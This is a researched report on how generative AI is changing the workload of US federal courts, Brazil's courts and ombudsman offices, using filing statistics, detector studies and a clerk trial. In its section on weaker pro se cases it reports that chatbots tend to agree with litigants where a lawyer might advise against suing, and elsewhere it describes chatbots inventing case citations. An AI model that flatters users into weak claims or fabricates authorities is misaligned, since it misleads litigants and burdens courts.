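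Vermont is the clearest example of AI helping to create cases. Its federal court used to receive about 45 pro se filings a year, excluding prisoners' petitions. In fiscal 2024 it received more than 1,100, nearly all from immigrants asking a judge to order the immigration service to decide their delayed applications. Shah and Levy traced the surge to online groups that shared instructions. One Reddit guide described having Microsoft's Copilot write the petition and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to review it.

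Delays of two years or more gave these applicants a reason to sue, and AI made suing cheap. They chose Vermont partly because its court was small and fast, so its speed also attracted some cases, though many of these may otherwise have gone to slower courts. Excluding Vermont lowers the national pro se share by less than half a percentage point.

Others had tried to hire a lawyer first. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager, contacted about 80 lawyers and legal organisations after universities rejected his son, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*. None took the case, so he and his son used AI to draft discrimination complaints against four universities. They have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

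The national evidence is less direct. In all but six states, pro se filings in fiscal 2025 exceeded the highest annual figure from 2005 to 2022, which makes a local cause unlikely. Shah and Levy ran 1,600 complaints, 200 from each year between 2019 and 2026, through Pangram, a commercial detector of AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from before 2023. Among complaints from 2023 it flagged 1.0%. That share rose to 3.5% the following year and 10.5% in 2025, then reached 18.0% in the first part of 2026. Because each year's sample had only 200 complaints, the flagged share among all complaints in early 2026 could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 24%.

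Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (2026) objects that such detectors are unreliable. They are more likely to flag the writing of people whose first language isn't English, they often miss paraphrased AI text, and the benchmark that Shah and Levy cite did not test Pangram on legal documents. These are good reasons to distrust the exact share, but they don't explain the trend, because a detector that mistook ordinary legal prose for AI would have flagged more than one complaint in 800 before 2023. If the detector missed AI text, the true share would be higher than the measured one.

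Another limitation is that the sample includes lawyers' complaints, although the Georgetown response describes all 1,600 as pro se. Lawyers' complaints are probably overrepresented, since lawyers, journalists and researchers supply most of the archive. The 18% is therefore not the share of pro se litigants who use AI, which Shah and Levy expect to be higher.

Even a perfect detector could not show that AI caused a lawsuit. Jason Tashea, a technology director at the National Center for State Courts, told Law360 Pulse that nobody has yet established whether AI is "driving litigation that otherwise would not have come to court". The Georgetown response makes the same objection, and Tashea probably wrote it. It refers to its author's earlier piece in Justice Tech Download, Tashea's newsletter, and Legal Talk Network's *Jason Tashea* describes him as a former Georgetown fellow.

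Shah and Levy concede in their paper that everyone gained access to the same chatbots at the same time, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison. They do not claim to have identified a causal effect and argue only that the series is hard to explain without AI. Shah went further in answers to Law360 Pulse, calling the results "overwhelmingly only really consistent" with a general-purpose technology. Cohen-Sasson said the rise "has to be something to do with the emergence of AI".

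The main rival explanation is economic hardship. Georgetown Law points to rising household debt and to Shah and Levy's own data, in which pro se filings grew 42% between 2008 and 2012. That growth shows that the old average of 11% concealed some variation and that hardship can matter. But people who fall behind on debts mostly become defendants, and the number of pro se defendants fell from an average of 4,650 a year in 2015–2022 to 3,896 in 2025. The number of pro se plaintiffs roughly doubled over the same period, from 19,705 to 39,167. Hardship should also have raised the share of pro se filers with a fee waiver, but that share fell from 42.3% to 35.9%.

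Politics may explain some of the increase in 2025. By October, the federal consumer protection agency had dropped or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's civil rights division had frozen new litigation, according to Georgetown Law. People who once relied on those agencies may have sued on their own. But the pro se share had already risen by three percentage points in fiscal 2024, before the change of administration. AI is probably the largest cause of the rise, though the number of cases it added is unknown.

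### What the 158% measures

A docket is a court's running record of a case, with an entry for each motion, response, order or hearing. Shah and Levy matched 46 million entries to cases in the 54 of 94 districts that publish complete data. To compare old and new cases fairly, they counted only entries from the first 180 days after filing.

In the second quarter of 2025, a court's pro se cases together generated 158% more of these entries than the average before AI. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, and the rest of the increase came from there being about 1.87 times as many cases (1.87 × 1.38 = 2.58). The average increase in total entries per court since late 2022 was smaller, at 64%, because the sharpest growth came in 2025. Some press coverage misreported the 158% as a rise within each case. For example, The Executive Brief's *AI is supercharging self-filed lawsuits, and courts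 are scrambling* reported that filings within cases had more than doubled.

Cases with lawyers on both sides also became busier, rising 23% from 18.2 entries to 22.5. Those lawyers can't have been responding to pro se opponents, because these cases had none. The pattern fits a contest in which writing now takes less effort for both sides. In pro se litigation, the number of cases grew first, and activity within them took off about two years later. That looks more like the result of a sudden drop in the effort needed to litigate, with any escalation coming later.

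The docket data also help test the claim that AI mattered most in formulaic cases. Shah and Levy divided 86 types of case by how often people represented themselves before AI. They labelled 48 simple, including civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination, and 38 complex, including patents and insurance. The courts publish a standard complaint form for most cases in the simple group and for none in the complex group. The pro se share rose sharply in the simple group but barely changed in the complex one. Cohen-Sasson found a broadly similar pattern. The pro se share rose from 28.2% to 35.6% in civil rights cases and did not change significantly in intellectual property cases.

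Measuring in percentage points exaggerates this contrast, because a doubling of pro se filings everywhere would raise their share much more in a category that started at 30% than in one that started at 5%. By mid-2025 the number of cases had grown by about 88% for simple types and 80% for complex ones, calculated by dividing the growth in entries per court by the growth in entries per case. Vermont's immigration suits could account for nearly half of the growth in complex cases, which might be closer to 40% without them. The two groups still differ, but AI seems to have helped people file complex cases too.

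The two groups differ more sharply in activity within cases. Docket entries per pro se case rose 48% in the simple group and stayed flat in the complex group. A chatbot may be enough to start a patent suit but of little help in keeping up with the other side's lawyers.

### Are the new cases weaker?

Among pro se cases that ended within 180 days, Shah and Levy found little sign of the weaker claims that easier filing should attract. Judges dismissed 60% of these cases before AI and 63% after. Settlements rose from 20% to 23%, clear losses fell from 19% to 13%, and clear wins stayed below 1%.

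Cohen-Sasson reached a less favourable conclusion by comparing complaints that looked AI-written with others from the same period. He collected 12,842 pro se complaints in civil rights and a broad category of suits under other federal statutes, and scored each for three features common in AI prose: sentences of similar length, a high density of words that chatbots favour, and a varied vocabulary. A complaint counted as AI-flagged if its average rank across the three was above the 75th percentile. Some people wrote like that before ChatGPT, so he subtracted the share of complaints that passed the threshold then. After the subtraction, the AI-flagged share was 13.9% for complaints written in free prose and 4.3% for those on court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's style.

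The measure is easier to inspect than Pangram, but cruder. The close match between its flags and ChatGPT's user numbers is weak support, because almost anything that rose steadily after 2022 would match them too. Better evidence is that all three features appeared together in 2.1% of complaints before ChatGPT and 8.3% after, a larger increase than the growth of each feature separately would produce.

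AI-flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4 in the rest, but they did worse in court. Judges dismissed 61.1% of them, compared with 53.6% of unflagged complaints, and 47.8% ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0%. Law360 Pulse reported that plaintiffs won 6.4% of flagged suits and 8.4% of the others, but these rates cover only the few cases that ended in a judgment with a clear winner. Only 47 flagged cases did, and plaintiffs won three of them.

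The two papers are compatible, because Cohen-Sasson separated out a minority of cases that Shah and Levy pooled with the rest. About 18% of the completed cases in his comparison were flagged. If their dismissal rate is 7.5 points higher, the overall rate rises by only 1.3 points, well within the three-point increase that Shah and Levy observed.

Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons for the gap. Chatbots are good at producing citations but worse at supplying the specific facts that make a claim plausible. Drafting a complaint used to take enough work to deter people with weak claims. A lawyer might also have talked them out of suing, whereas a chatbot tends to agree with them.

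The gap may also be partly due to timing. AI use grew every year, so flagged complaints are more recent on average, and many are still pending. Those that have ended will include a disproportionate number of quick dismissals. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that unfinished cases could distort the results. Shah and Levy's fixed window of 180 days avoids this problem but misses every case that takes longer.

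Georgetown Law reads the same outcomes more optimistically, noting that losses fell and settlements rose. Settlements within 180 days rose from roughly 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of the people who settled presumably got something they would not otherwise have had, even if the average case is no stronger. A weak case can also be less work for the courts than a strong one if it ends before the defendant answers, though someone still has to read the complaint and its extra citations to find out that it's weak.

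### What judges and their staff may use

Robert Conrad, who directs the federal courts' Administrative Office, wrote to Senator Chuck Grassley in October 2025 that interim guidance issued that July allows judges and staff to use and test AI tools. The guidance warns them against delegating core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, and recommends that they check whatever the tools produce. Individual courts can set their own rules. Shah and Levy write that the Judicial Conference, which sets policy for the federal courts, prohibits judges from drafting opinions with AI, but this appears too strong.

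Grassley had asked about two orders that judges withdrew in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out serious errors. Judge Julien Neals's opinion in a New Jersey securities case contained invented quotations. Judge Henry Wingate's order in a Mississippi dispute over a ban on diversity programmes named the wrong parties and misquoted state law. Neals told Grassley that an intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and Wingate told him that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help write the draft. Both said that the drafts had gone out before the usual review.

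Wingate responded by having a second clerk review every draft and attaching printed copies of the cases it cites. These sensible precautions use up some of the time that AI saves. A litigant whose chatbot invents a case may lose a lawsuit or pay a fine, but a judge who makes the same mistake damages confidence in the court. Judges therefore have to check more than litigants do, and the same tool will save them less time.

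Many of them still want to adapt. Sherman's *Rising Pro Se Filings Push Federal Courts to Examine Case Management* describes a new Judicial AI Consortium whose members urge courts to improve case management rather than restrict access. Shah and Levy suggest letting judges use more AI and sending simple cases to magistrate judges, who assist the district judges, or to a new lower court that would sort them mostly with AI.

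### Fees, sanctions and limits

Federal courts already had many obstacles to filing before AI, and the $405 filing fee does not seem to have stopped the surge. Combining Cohen-Sasson's filing counts with his fee-waiver rates suggests that the number of pro se plaintiffs who paid the fee rose by roughly 70%, and the number with a waiver by roughly 30%. The fee is small compared with what a lawyer would have charged.

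Judges have mostly relied on penalties for false statements. In June 2023 a New York judge fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 for a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up, and many similar sanctions have followed. These sanctions encourage people to check their citations, but do little about long, accurate complaints that have no chance of succeeding.

Other judges have issued orders requiring filers to disclose whether they used AI or to certify that a person checked its output. Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Dallas, issued one of the first in May 2023. The appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi proposed a similar rule for lawyers and unrepresented people, then dropped it in 2024. Shah and Levy write that most district courts now require lawyers to certify whether they used AI. A certificate may improve accuracy, but it takes seconds to add, so it hardly reduces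 the number of filings.

Courts can also order someone who sues repeatedly to ask permission before filing again, but this is poorly suited to the new cases. In Cohen-Sasson's sample, 79% of AI-flagged complaints came from people who had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of unflagged ones.

Limits on length and repetition look more promising. Judge Patrick Schiltz of Minnesota wrote, in dismissing a pro se suit, that a litigant "cannot dump hundreds of pages of documents on a court". In a case that an Ohio defence lawyer described to Law360 Pulse, a plaintiff filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI's help. The court struck most of them and eventually dismissed the case. The defence lawyer thought the plaintiff had a viable claim and would have recovered something if she had been represented. A page limit at the start might have saved the court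 time and given her a better chance. Such a rule would also have to limit the number of submissions, since litigants can split a long argument across several motions.

### The net capacity ratio

The table uses Shah and Levy's figures to estimate roughly how much busier the courts have become. It starts with 100 non-prisoner civil cases before AI and applies the 14.4% growth in filings and the 16.8% pro se share of fiscal 2025.

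| | Before AI | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Pro se cases | 11 | 19 |
| Docket entries in each, first 180 days | 16.9 | 23.3 |
| Represented cases | 89 | 95 |
| Docket entries in each, first 180 days | 18.2 | 22.5 |
| Total docket entries | about 1,810 | about 2,580 |

Total entries rise by about 43%, or by about 30% with Cohen-Sasson's slower growth in filings. In the 43% estimate, about two-thirds of the additional entries come from represented cases, which supports Georgetown Law's complaint that talk of a "burden" unfairly singles out people without lawyers. However, entries are a poor measure of work, because an entry may be a scheduling notice or a 200-page motion, and a pro se motion probably takes longer to understand than a lawyer's.

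Capacity has grown a little for reasons unrelated to AI. U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile* lists 677 district judgeships in every year from 2021 to 2026, but the total time they sat vacant fell from 905 months in the year to March 2023 to 317 in the year to March 2026. That is equivalent to adding 49 judges, or about 8%. If AI added nothing to capacity and work grew in line with docket entries, the net capacity ratio would be between 1.08/1.43 and 1.08/1.30, or 0.76 to 0.83. If work grew only in line with the number of cases, it would be between 0.94 and 1.05.

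So far, the speed of cases suggests the higher range. The share of pro se cases that ended within 180 days has stayed in its pre-pandemic range, and the pattern is similar for represented cases. Because so many more pro se cases arrived, courts must have gone from closing about 2,000 a quarter to over 4,000 by mid-2025. Closures followed filings, as they did in Israel and Slovenia, though judges and staff may have kept up only by giving each case less thought. It's also early, since docket activity only took off in 2025 and many cases last longer than six months.

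The most recent national figures look worse, but mostly for reasons other than AI. In the year to March 2026, district courts received 439,069 civil and criminal filings and closed 371,749 cases, a clearance rate of 85%. Pending cases rose from 492,531 to 554,550. Civil filings were about 36,000 higher than in fiscal 2025. Prisoners' petitions account for about 80% of that increase, and other civil filings rose by only about 3%. Suits against the federal government rose from 14.8% of new civil cases in August 2025 (TRAC, *Civil Filings for August 2025*) to 36.9% in March 2026 (TRAC, *Civil Filings for March 2026*). Together these shifts suggest that the surge came from immigration detainees asking judges to release them rather than from people using chatbots.

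The latest pro se count is harder to interpret because the period it covers is unclear. eDiscovery Today's *A Spike in Pro Se Filings Is Not Leading to Success* relays a figure of 29,323 suits "so far in 2026", as of May. If that covers the eight months since the fiscal year began in October, the annual rate is about 44,000, only 6% above fiscal 2025. If it covers fewer months, growth is still rapid.

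To absorb a 43% increase in work with 8% more judges, the courts would need AI to help them work about 1.3 times as fast. Doubling the speed of half the work, including the time spent checking AI output, would be enough. That is a modest target for the technology, but judges would have to use AI in far more of their work than their current guidance encourages. Brazil's courts already use AI widely enough to show whether such a gain is realistic.

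## Brazil's courts: judges and lawyers both use AI

Brazilian courts adopted AI because they had more work than they could handle, according to Portulans Institute's *Artificial Intelligence in Brazilian Courts* (2025). In 2024 the average Brazilian judge received 2,103 new cases and closed 2,389, while the European averages were 249 and 252. These figures come from *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025), the annual statistical report of the National Council of Justice (CNJ), which supervises every Brazilian court except the Supreme Court.

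One judge can close that many cases partly because many of them are alike. A city may sue thousands of residents over unpaid property tax, and thousands of pensioners may challenge the same benefit rule. AI handles repetitive work well, which helps lawyers as well as judges. A lawyer who has drafted one such claim with a chatbot can produce the next hundred with little effort.

### The tools on each side

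The Supreme Court takes a constitutional appeal only if its question matters beyond the people in the case, a requirement Brazilian law calls general repercussion. Lower courts then apply the court's answer to similar cases. Two AI tools support this filter. Victor identifies appeals on questions the court has already taken up, so the court can send them back. VitórIA groups cases by topic to show which questions come up most often. STF and CNJ's *Prestação de Contas da Gestão* (2025), an account of Justice Luís Roberto Barroso's two years as head of both institutions, reports that VitórIA helped the court create 32 new general repercussion topics.

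The Supreme Court launched MarIA, its first generative AI tool, during Barroso's presidency. It began with three tasks: drafting the standardised summary of a decision, drafting the report that sets out the history of an appeal, and making a first analysis of complaints that another court has defied a Supreme Court ruling. All three take up staff time, but a justice still has to decide the case.

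Lower courts have built their own tools. *AI and Judicial Productivity* (Pierri, Fontenele and Nunes, 2026) cites a count of 140 AI and automation initiatives in 62 courts by 2023. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Brazil AI Justice Atlas* describes systems for case management, legal research and predictive analysis, including APOIA and ASSIS. The institute's *Brazil* profile has a longer list, which also covers police, prosecutors and defence lawyers and includes ChatGPT and Claude.

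A 2025 resolution from the National Council of Justice (CNJ) requires human supervision of the courts' AI systems, classifies them as low or high risk, and provides for regular audits. Judges also receive mandatory training. But the Portulans Institute warns that people outside the courts have difficulty supervising the systems.

Lawyers were also using generative AI daily by 2025, according to Rest of World, a news outlet that covers technology outside the West. It also reported a CNJ official's view that AI is increasing litigation. *The AI Arms Race in the Courts*, published by the legal directory company Chambers, describes consumer disputes in which companies answer automated claims with automated responses. Such disputes may become contests between automated systems, with judges having to read what both sides' systems produce.

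In 2024 the CNJ also advised judges on how to handle what it calls abusive litigation, meaning reckless or unfounded suits and single disputes that a lawyer splits into many. It is developing a system called Atalaia to detect patterns of abuse and predict trends in litigation. Splitting disputes also inflates the count of new cases, because one dispute over a bank account can be recorded as five.

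### How fast cases have grown

The table gives the national totals, in millions except for the clearance rate and the number of judges.

| Year | New cases | Closed | Clearance rate | Pending at year's end | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 25.3 | – | – | – | – |
| 2023 | 36.9 | 37.4 | 101% | 84.1 | – |
| 2024 | 39.4 | 44.8 | 114% | 80.6 | 18,748 |
| 2025 | 40.9 | 45.2 | 110% | 75.5 | about 19,100 |

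The 2023 row is the 2024 figures minus the changes that the CNJ reported for 2024. The 2025 figures come from Souza and Cockell (2026), whose article in *Correio Jurídico* summarises the CNJ's next annual report. The number of closed cases is calculated from the clearance rate they give, and the number of judges from the average of 2,366 closures per judge.

Campos (2026), in *Data Venia*, uses slightly different figures, taken from the ConJur legal yearbook. New cases rose 61% in 16 years, to 40.7 million in 2025, while the number of judges rose 18%, from 13,683 in 2009 to 16,108. The yearbook evidently counts judges differently from the CNJ, so its figures show the trend but shouldn't be mixed with the CNJ's.

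Comparisons that start in 2020 exaggerate the recent growth in litigation, because the pandemic kept many disputes out of court that year. 2009 is a safer starting point. About three-quarters of the increase between 2009 and 2025 had already happened by 2023, when lawyers were only beginning to use generative AI.

New cases have since grown faster, however, rising by an average of 5.3% a year from 2023 to 2025, compared with 2.7% a year from 2009 to 2023. The totals for 2024 need two corrections, which work in opposite directions, before they can be used as evidence about AI.

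The first correction is for elections. New cases rose by 2.5 million in 2024, but the state, labour, federal and superior courts account for only about 1.3 million of that. Nearly all the rest must have come from the electoral courts, which are busy in election years and were almost idle in 2023. The second correction is for tax-collection suits, which fell by 1.2 million in 2024 because of new rules. Without electoral cases and tax suits, new cases rose by about 7% in 2024. They rose by about 7% again in 2025 if the electoral courts were as quiet as in 2023 and the number of new tax suits stayed level.

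Steady growth of 7% is consistent with the CNJ official's view that AI is adding to litigation, but only weak evidence for that view. Growth in 2024 was uneven: new cases rose 14.5% in the labour courts and 3.3% in the state courts, but fell 5.6% in the federal courts. Lawyers in all these courts had access to the same chatbots, so something other than AI must explain much of the difference. The falls in tax suits and the courts' other efforts to reduce litigation explain part of it.

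The courts also generate some of their own new cases. Only 24.7 million of the 40.9 million in 2025 were new lawsuits, including suits to collect debts that can be enforced without a trial. The other 16 million or so were later stages of existing disputes, such as appeals or the enforcement of judgments, which the CNJ counts separately. When judges use AI to decide cases faster, the appeals and enforcement cases that follow come sooner, so the official count of new cases rises even if no more people sue.

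### The rules on tax suits

Brazilian governments, especially city governments, have long used the courts to collect unpaid taxes. At the end of 2023, 26.9 million tax-collection suits were pending, almost a third of the courts' backlog. Many concerned small debts, and the courts often could not find the debtor or anything to seize.

The Supreme Court and the CNJ introduced three rules to deal with them. Before suing, a tax authority must now register the unpaid debt with a notary, a step called protest that can make it harder for the debtor to get credit. Judges must end suits over debts of up to R$10,000 if nothing useful has happened for more than a year and the court has not served the debtor or seized any assets. They must also end suits that lack the debtor's taxpayer number, because without it a court has little chance of finding the right person or their assets.

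According to the STF and CNJ, courts ended about 13 million tax suits between October 2023 and July 2025, and the number pending fell to 17.8 million. New tax suits dropped 37%, from 3.13 million in 2023 to 1.96 million in 2024. The amount that cities collected through notarial protest rose 124%, as tax authorities moved much of the collection from judges to notaries.

Preventing a new suit saves a court more work than ending an inactive one. A suit in which nothing has happened for a year adds to the backlog but takes little staff time, so ending millions of them reduces the backlog much more than it frees staff. Keeping out more than a million new suits a year does free staff, who would otherwise have to register each one and try to serve the debtor.

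In 2025 the backlog fell by 3.4 million cases, but pending tax suits fell by 4.4 million, or 21%, so the backlog of all other cases grew by about a million. It would have grown by about 1.5 million if a Supreme Court ruling on the workers' severance fund (FGTS) had not allowed one regional federal court to end about 500,000 cases.

The pattern looks similar over two years. From the end of 2023 to the end of 2025, pending tax suits fell by about 10.6 million and the total backlog fell by 8.6 million, so other pending cases rose by about 2 million. This estimate is less reliable because the CNJ appears to have revised its figures. It first reported a backlog of 80.6 million for the end of 2024, but the fall it reported for 2025 implies a starting point of 78.9 million. That difference of 1.7 million is nearly as large as the estimated rise in other cases.

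The average age of pending cases fell by five months, from four years in 2024 to three years and seven months in 2025. Part of that drop reflects a change in the mix of cases rather than faster courts. Pending tax suits were much older than other pending cases, averaging six years and nine months in 2024 against two years and eleven months, and their share of the backlog shrank. Even if the ages of both groups had not changed, that smaller share would have cut the overall average by about two months.

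### What is left for AI to explain

Courts closed 7.4 million more cases in 2024 than the year before, an increase of 20%. If they ended the 13 million tax suits at an even pace, they closed about 7 million of them that year. Some of those would have ended anyway, but the rules probably account for most of the increase.

Courts appear to have closed roughly 3 to 6% more cases other than tax suits in 2025 than in 2024. Changes in the number of pending tax suits, together with new filings, suggest that courts closed 7 or 8 million tax suits in 2024 and about 6.4 million in 2025, assuming that tax authorities filed as many in 2025 as the year before. Subtracting these from total closures leaves about 37 million other cases closed in 2024 and 39 million in 2025.

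The number of judges rose by about 2%. Spending on the courts rose by 12% before adjusting for inflation, from R$146.5 billion in 2024 to a record R$164 billion in 2025 (Jornal de Brasília, *Gastos do Judiciário batem recorde e chegam a R$ 164 bilhões*, 2026). More spending does not necessarily lead to more decisions, though. Judges and staff may also have worked faster because more cases came in, as judges did in Israel and Slovenia. Any contribution from AI to the number of closures in 2025 can be at most the few percentage points that remain.

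AI may still have saved a lot of time. Staff may have used that time for more careful work, or AI may have kept output from falling as cases became longer. AI or simpler software could also have helped courts find the tax suits that qualified for closure, but courts could close them only because the rules allowed it.

Under the CNJ's main target for judges, courts must decide more cases than they receive. CNJ's *Metas Nacionais aprovadas no 19º ENPJ* (2025) limits the 2026 target to cases in which a judge has to establish who is right. Ending old tax suits therefore doesn't help courts meet it, because neither collection suits nor suspended cases count. Meeting the target would not prove that disputes end sooner, because a decided case can come back as an appeal or an enforcement case.

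Some of the pressure seems to have moved to the appeal courts. TJBA's *Resumo Estatístico Mensal* (2026), a report from the state court of Bahia, shows a clearance rate of 109.8% in ordinary trial courts in June 2026, but 82.8% on appeal and 84.9% in the panels that hear appeals from small-claims courts. The rate across all levels was 99.6%, but the backlog was growing on appeal and shrinking in the ordinary trial courts. Nationally, the superior courts, which sit above the state and regional courts, received 13% more cases in 2024 and closed 10% more, but their backlog grew by 6%.

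Brazil's Superior Court of Justice (STJ) had 138,158 cases awaiting a first judgment in October 2024. It responded by bringing in temporary auxiliary judges, first for criminal cases and from August 2025 for another section of the court. It also introduced an AI tool, STJ Logos. Because the extra judges and the software arrived together, a fall in the backlog would not show whether the judges or the software had caused it.

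The Supreme Court has reduced its backlog far more than any other court here. Pending cases have fallen by almost 86% since their 2006 peak, and Mac Cord (2026), in *STF fecha 2025 com o menor volume de processos em duas décadas*, credits the general repercussion filter. MarIA cannot have contributed much, because the backlog fell by only about 4,400 cases (18.8%, to 19,118) during Barroso's presidency, out of a total fall of more than 100,000 since 2006. Victor and VitórIA may have done more because they help apply the filter, and sending back a thousand appeals on the same question saves more work than drafting their summaries faster.

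### A trial in Ceará

The best evidence on how an AI tool affected Brazilian court staff comes from the north-eastern state of Ceará, whose courts received 692,630 new cases in 2025. Pierri and colleagues, working with the Inter-American Development Bank, tested the tool, called MIDAS, in the office that handles paperwork for 104 court units in Fortaleza, the state capital.

When a judge issues a ruling, a clerk in this office works out what should happen next and prepares the necessary document, such as a summons or a notice to the parties. Suppose judges order summonses in ten debt cases. A clerk would normally open each case, identify the ruling, choose a template, fill in the details and register the document. MIDAS compares the text of the rulings and groups the ten together, so the clerk works out the response once and produces all ten documents as a batch, changing only details such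 as names and addresses.

The trial ran from 30 June to 14 August 2025 and involved 62 clerks, of whom 37 had access to MIDAS and 25 worked in the usual way. A program randomly drew some rulings from the groups MIDAS had formed and sent them to the clerks without MIDAS. The court did not assign the clerks at random.

Clerks with MIDAS produced about ten more documents a day, an increase of 37%. Pierri and colleagues estimate that this cut the time per document from about 16 minutes to 12, assuming clerks spend an eight-hour day on nothing else. Those times are rounded. The increase implies that clerks started at about 26 documents a day, and that the time per document fell from 18 minutes to 13, so the saving is four or five minutes per document.

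The estimate of 9.9 documents is only just statistically significant, with a standard error of 4.7. The result held up when the researchers removed every clerk who had ever produced more than 100 documents in a day, so a few unusually fast clerks can't account for the whole difference. Removing them lowered the estimate to between 8 and 9 but made it more precise.

A bigger problem is that the two groups did different work. MIDAS needs time to collect similar rulings, so managers sent most of the urgent ones to the clerks without it. Urgent rulings made up 44% of that group's documents and 2% of the MIDAS group's. Even among rulings of normal priority, judgments made up 16% of the MIDAS group's documents and 7% of the other group's, although random assignment should have made the shares similar. Adjusting for urgency and type of ruling left the estimate almost unchanged at 10.5. But the analysis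 has no measure of how fast each clerk worked before the trial, so the MIDAS group may have been faster to begin with.

Pierri and colleagues describe 37% as a lower bound because 22 of the 37 clerks in the MIDAS group used the tool for only part of their work. That would be right if the groups were otherwise equal. But the true effect could be smaller than 37% if the MIDAS group had faster clerks or easier rulings in ways the adjustment missed.

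The trial also found that rulings in the MIDAS group waited longer for their documents, with a median of six days compared with one day in the other group. When urgent rulings are left out, the medians are six days and two. The difference in the mix of cases may explain some of this gap, but grouping can itself cause delay, because the first ruling in a batch has to wait for others like it. An office can therefore produce more documents per hour while each person waits longer for theirs. Waits might fall for everyone once the tool has cleared enough of the queue, but six weeks was too short to show that.

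MIDAS also affects only the paperwork that follows a ruling. If that paperwork took up a tenth of the work on a case, doing it 37% faster would make the whole case less than 3% faster, because the judge's work would take as long as before. Pierri and colleagues note that cases returned to the judge sooner might simply wait there, and that clerks may use some of the time saved to make their day less tiring. The trial did not assess the quality of the documents either, although a grouping mistake wastes time and doesn't change who wins.

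### Did Brazil gain ground?

Nationally, case closures grew by a factor of 1.21 from 2023 to 2025 and new cases by a factor of 1.11, which gives a net capacity ratio of about 1.09. This ratio exaggerates how much the courts' capacity grew because it counts ending a dormant tax suit the same as deciding a contested claim.

Excluding tax suits, closures rose by about 3 to 6% from 2024 to 2025 and new cases by about 4%. The ratio was therefore between 0.99 and 1.02, assuming that the average case took as much work in both years. The courts' capacity has grown more than closures have if AI has made claims longer, as it seems to have done in Britain, and judges have examined them just as carefully, but it has grown less if judges have been skimming.

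Brazil gained ground on its backlog mainly by changing which cases its courts accept and how long they keep them. Otherwise, the courts have roughly kept pace with rapid growth, an achievement for judges who already close more than nine times as many cases as their European colleagues. AI may have helped them keep pace. Finding out would require comparing similar courts with and without the tools and following cases to the end. Ceará's courts are planning a statewide randomised trial that will add a tool to help judges draft decisions, so it can test whether faster clerks and faster drafting shorten the queue or only move it to another stage.

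## Ombudsmen, benefit courts and public agencies: complaints written with AI

Brazil's courts cut their backlog mainly by changing which cases they accept. Complaint bodies find this harder, because many exist to serve people who can't afford to go to court. An ombudsman investigates complaints against public bodies or companies, usually without charging the person who complains. Germany's social courts, which hear disputes over benefits, don't charge claimants either. People can write to these bodies in their own words and at almost any length. AI makes complaints easier to write, so it could raise these bodies' workload even more than it has raised that of the US federal courts, where plaintiffs face a filing fee and formal rules.

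### The search for flooded services

Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026), in *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, looked for public services in 12 countries that AI may be overloading. They call this "agentic flooding", although in nearly every case they found, people used a chatbot to write the text and then submitted it themselves.

The search covered 13 areas of government in each country, such as tax, housing and freedom of information. For each area, a language model with web access listed services that might be affected, which produced 2,288 candidates. Models then gathered and reviewed evidence on nearly all of them, and Schmitz decided which to keep. To qualify, a service needed a plausible way for AI to make requests easier to produce and evidence that requests had become more numerous or more complex. The government body or a reputable outside source, such as a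 news outlet, also had to attribute the change to AI.

Only 84 candidates, fewer than 4%, met all three conditions. The requirement for a public statement about AI excluded the most candidates. Officials blamed AI in 58 of the 84 cases (69%), and only outside sources did so in the other 26.

Requests became more complex in 76 cases (90%) and more numerous in 50 (60%). Both happened in 42 cases. In another 34, requests only became more complex, so an agency that only counted complaints would have missed them. In the remaining 8, requests only became more numerous. The true split may be more even, because officials can recognise AI more easily in a long, oddly polished letter than in a short form. The search probably missed many services where AI added requests without changing how they looked.

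Schmitz and colleagues rightly draw no causal conclusion. They had no similar services unaffected by AI for comparison, and demand also depends on the economy and policy changes. Only 25 of the 84 cases have yearly figures, which is too few to show whether demand in most of the 84 began to rise only after 2022, and some of those figures were already rising before ChatGPT appeared.

They argue that any rival explanation would require officials in many countries to have made the same mistake independently. This is less persuasive than it sounds, because officials everywhere read the same news about AI, and an overstretched agency has reason to blame an outside cause rather than its own failings. But officials also read the letters, so their accounts are better evidence of how complaints have changed than of why people complained.

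### The European Ombudsman

The European Ombudsman investigates complaints about EU institutions. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) gives enough detail to separate growth in complaints from growth in substantive work.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints handled | 2,264 | 3,490 | +54% |
| Outside the office's remit | 1,389 | 2,249 | +62% |
| Within its remit | 875 | 1,241 | +42% |
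| Inquiries opened | 415 | 492 | +19% |
| Inquiries closed | 427 | 405 | −5% |

The office attributes part of the rise to AI tools that tell people the office exists. If so, chatbots helped people find out where to complain as well as write the complaint. The advice was often wrong. Inadmissible complaints rose 86%, often because people had not yet contacted the institution they were complaining about, and in many cases that institution was not responsible for the problem.

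AI is a plausible cause of the increase, but not the only one. Complaints stayed between 2,166 and 2,392 a year from 2021 to 2024, so the first two years of ChatGPT had no visible effect. In 2025 the office also had a new ombudswoman, ran a publicity campaign for its 30th anniversary and received mass complaints about the Middle East and Romania's annulled presidential election. A similar increase at another EU body strengthens the case for AI. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions use personal data, received 2,725 complaints in 2025, up from 555, according to Agence Europe's *European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) reports a sharp increase in complaints* (2026). Most were inadmissible, and the supervisor linked the increase to AI tools.

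The ombudsman's main performance measures held up well. Its clearance rate fell from 101% to 97%, but the average length of an inquiry also fell, from 168 days to 150, according to the European Ombudsman's *Annual Activity Report of the Authorising Officer by Delegation* (2026). Combined with the number of complaints registered, the clearance rates imply that staff closed about 50% more cases than in 2024.

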